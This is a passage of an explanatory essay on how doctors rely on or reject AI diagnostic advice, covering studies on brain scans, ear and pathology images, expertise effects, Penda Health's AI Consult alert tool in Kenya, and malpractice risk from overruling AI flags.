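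*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in October 2026. It has the same sample, number of scans and three conditions, so it is almost certainly the journal version. Fifty of the participants were expert radiologists, and the AI was right on 80% of the scans.

The AI's 80% accuracy helps explain the result, because in each session with AI a participant had 40 chances to reject right advice and only ten to accept wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues biased the AI in half of the cases that came with predictions, and every distinction the labels made in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* was false. The studies therefore do not disagree about how doctors behave. A doctor who gives an AI's advice the same weight everywhere will mostly err by rejecting right advice when the AI is good and by accepting wrong advice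 when it is bad.

Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. Someone who is right on 80% of scans alone would be right on about 88% with such advice. The 1.84 figure combines the effects of the advice and the annotations and covers only correct advice, so it doesn't show what the annotations added or whether they made wrong advice more persuasive.

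A mark on a scan can direct a doctor to a small bleed she overlooked, and she may recognise it once she looks there. The mark would then be easy to check, like the route through a maze, which would fit the larger benefit on difficult scans with bleeding. But if the AI misses a bleed, it has nothing to mark. The annotations did not make reading significantly faster. With correct advice, participants took 1.8 seconds less per scan than without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

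*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) supports the same conclusion across a wider range of medicine. More than 300 medical professionals gave a diagnosis and then saw an AI's opinion in six settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. Accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, and appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%. Ignoring the AI was more common and more damaging than following it too readily.

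In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Their initial diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they accepted the AI's recommendation in 79% of those cases.

They also chose well which recommendations to accept. The exact rates depend on how often the AI was right in the cases where they rejected its advice, but they accepted at least 84% of right recommendations and at most 33% of wrong ones. That is a sensitivity of at least 1.4, compared with 0.43 in Berger and colleagues' pooled data.

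The conditions favoured switching, because the clinicians' first diagnosis was right in at most 46 of the 499 disagreements. They may have been unsure of most of their wrong diagnoses, and a disease may be easier to recognise on the image once someone has named it. Over all 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and replaced 46 right diagnoses with wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the clinicians in 13 of these 46 changes, but it had confirmed their right diagnosis in the other 33, which are harder to explain.

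### What expertise changes

The ear study also shows how clinicians at different levels handled disagreement:

| | Accepted the AI's answer | Were right when they rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 66% (50 of 76) | 42% (11 of 26) |
| Senior residents | 84% (157 of 187) | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Junior residents | 80% (188 of 236) | 17% (8 of 48) |

Professors rejected the AI's advice most often. Their rejections were right far more often than those of junior residents, but still wrong more than half the time. Senior residents rejected less advice than professors, and their rejections were right about as often. The numbers are small, but they suggest that experience helps doctors choose which advice to reject more than it stops them from rejecting too much.

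Expertise can also make mistakes less serious. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), pathologists with AI assistance missed a cancer in 35 of 312 readings of slides that contained one. The AI's diagnosis was also wrong in 19 of the 35. For some of these slides, the pathologists had found the cancer when working without AI.

When specialists in head and neck disease misread these slides, they tended to diagnose a severe precancerous change, which is a less dangerous error than missing the disease altogether. The 19 shared errors came from six cases, and the AI's confidence was low in all of them. A display that withheld the AI's advice when its confidence was low might have prevented some of these errors.

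Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports on an MIT study of skin diseases in which laypeople tended to defer to wrong AI advice, while clinicians caught more of the AI's errors. The effect of explanations also depended on how much people knew. According to AuntMinnie, Schramm and colleagues gave 12 doctors 40 brain MRI scans to diagnose, and a language model helped them less the more experienced they were.

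AI can also affect people in the same job differently. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a study in which AI made some radiologists better and others worse. A hospital that tests a display only on its most enthusiastic specialists may learn little about how the display will affect everyone else.

### A system that speaks up when it disagrees

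*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the workings and results of AI Consult, a tool designed around disagreement between the AI and the clinician. The tool is used in the clinics of Penda Health, a primary care provider in Nairobi, Kenya, where most of the clinicians are *clinical officers* with three years of training and a one-year internship.

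The clinician works in the electronic medical record as usual. Whenever she finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to the next one, the software sends the record so far to a language model. The model returns one of three colours, a reason and a suggested action:

- *Green* means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- *Yellow* means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which she can open or ignore.
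- *Red* means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which she must read and acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert led one clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. The alert forced her to look at the objection, but she still made the decision.

The first version of Penda's tool, from February 2024, gave advice only when clinicians pressed a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct feedback. The second version checks every visit in the background. Like the German screening programme, it lets clinicians commit to an answer first and interrupts them only if it finds a problem.

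The team first considered checking the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another check before the clinician had finished writing, which produced a run of pointless pop-ups. Alerts for missing details in a patient's history came too often, so the team relaxed that threshold, but missing vital signs could still trigger a red alert. They chose GPT-4o largely because it answered quickly enough for clinicians to act on its advice.

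Penda tested the tool by giving it to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians at 15 clinics, and independent doctors checked the records for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

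Judging from these figures, about 35% of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error and about 55% contained a treatment error. A tool like this would probably prevent fewer errors in a clinic that made fewer without it.

Patients' own reports were less conclusive. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not significant. Most primary care patients get better anyway, so even a real improvement would be hard to detect this way. Safety reports contained no case in which the AI's advice had actively caused harm.

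The reduction in errors is the best evidence here from ordinary clinical work, but part of it may reflect better notes rather than better care. The AI read the records and prompted clinicians to fill gaps in them, and the doctors who counted errors judged those same records. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where a fuller note is most likely to look like better care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which makes the model.

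The effect grew after Penda began encouraging clinicians to use the tool, so the screen alone does not explain the results. The study had no recommendation-only condition, so it can't separate the effect of the three colours from the effect of the advice.

Interruptions were common. The share of visits with an initial red output fell from 45% to 35% during the study, whereas alerts in the German screening programme appeared in under 1% of examinations. Korom and colleagues take the fall as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid errors before the AI pointed them out, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up. Either way, clinicians who see red in a third of their visits could start to dismiss it by habit, so a clinic would need to check whether the benefit lasts.

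### Who pays for each mistake

Doctors also have to consider what happens to them if they are wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on experiments in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented malpractice cases to mock juries. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died.

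When the AI had flagged the disease and the radiologist had overruled it, 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. They did so less often when the AI had also missed the disease. Simulated verdicts are only a rough guide to real ones, and there are few legal precedents, but a radiologist who hears of these results has a reason to accept any flag.

Accepting a false alarm has few consequences for the doctor. The patient has an unnecessary scan and some days of worry, and someone else usually pays the bill. Bernstein fears that doctors will order extra tests to protect themselves, a practice known as *defensive medicine*. This pressure could reduce the underreliance seen with brain scans, but by making doctors follow all positive findings more often, including the wrong ones.

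Some of that extra caution may be good for patients. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *M* the harm from missing the disease, and *F* the harm from an unnecessary follow-up. Acting on the flag is better for the patient if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If missing a bleed is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, a doctor should act on any flag with more than about a 5% chance of being right. Most of the flags she accepted near that threshold would be false alarms, and an accuracy score would count each one as overreliance. If the AI reports no disease but the doctor has seen something suspicious, she should need much stronger evidence before she accepts the recommendation. A designer therefore has to count errors separately for positive and negative recommendations.

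Mock jurors were less likely to rule against the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. Recording the AI's false alarm rate beside each flag could therefore protect a doctor who overruled it for good reason, as well as help her decide. Bernstein's team also found that double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk, if doctors have the time. The American Medical Association wants laws that shield doctors from liability when AI products harm patients and require AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

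Another response is to avoid putting the doctor in this position. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes an early version of the chest X-ray study by Agarwal and colleagues. They calculated that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI could be corrected, it was best to assign cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. No radiologist would then have to overrule a machine and defend that choice in court, but the hospital or the software company would have to answer for the AI's errors.
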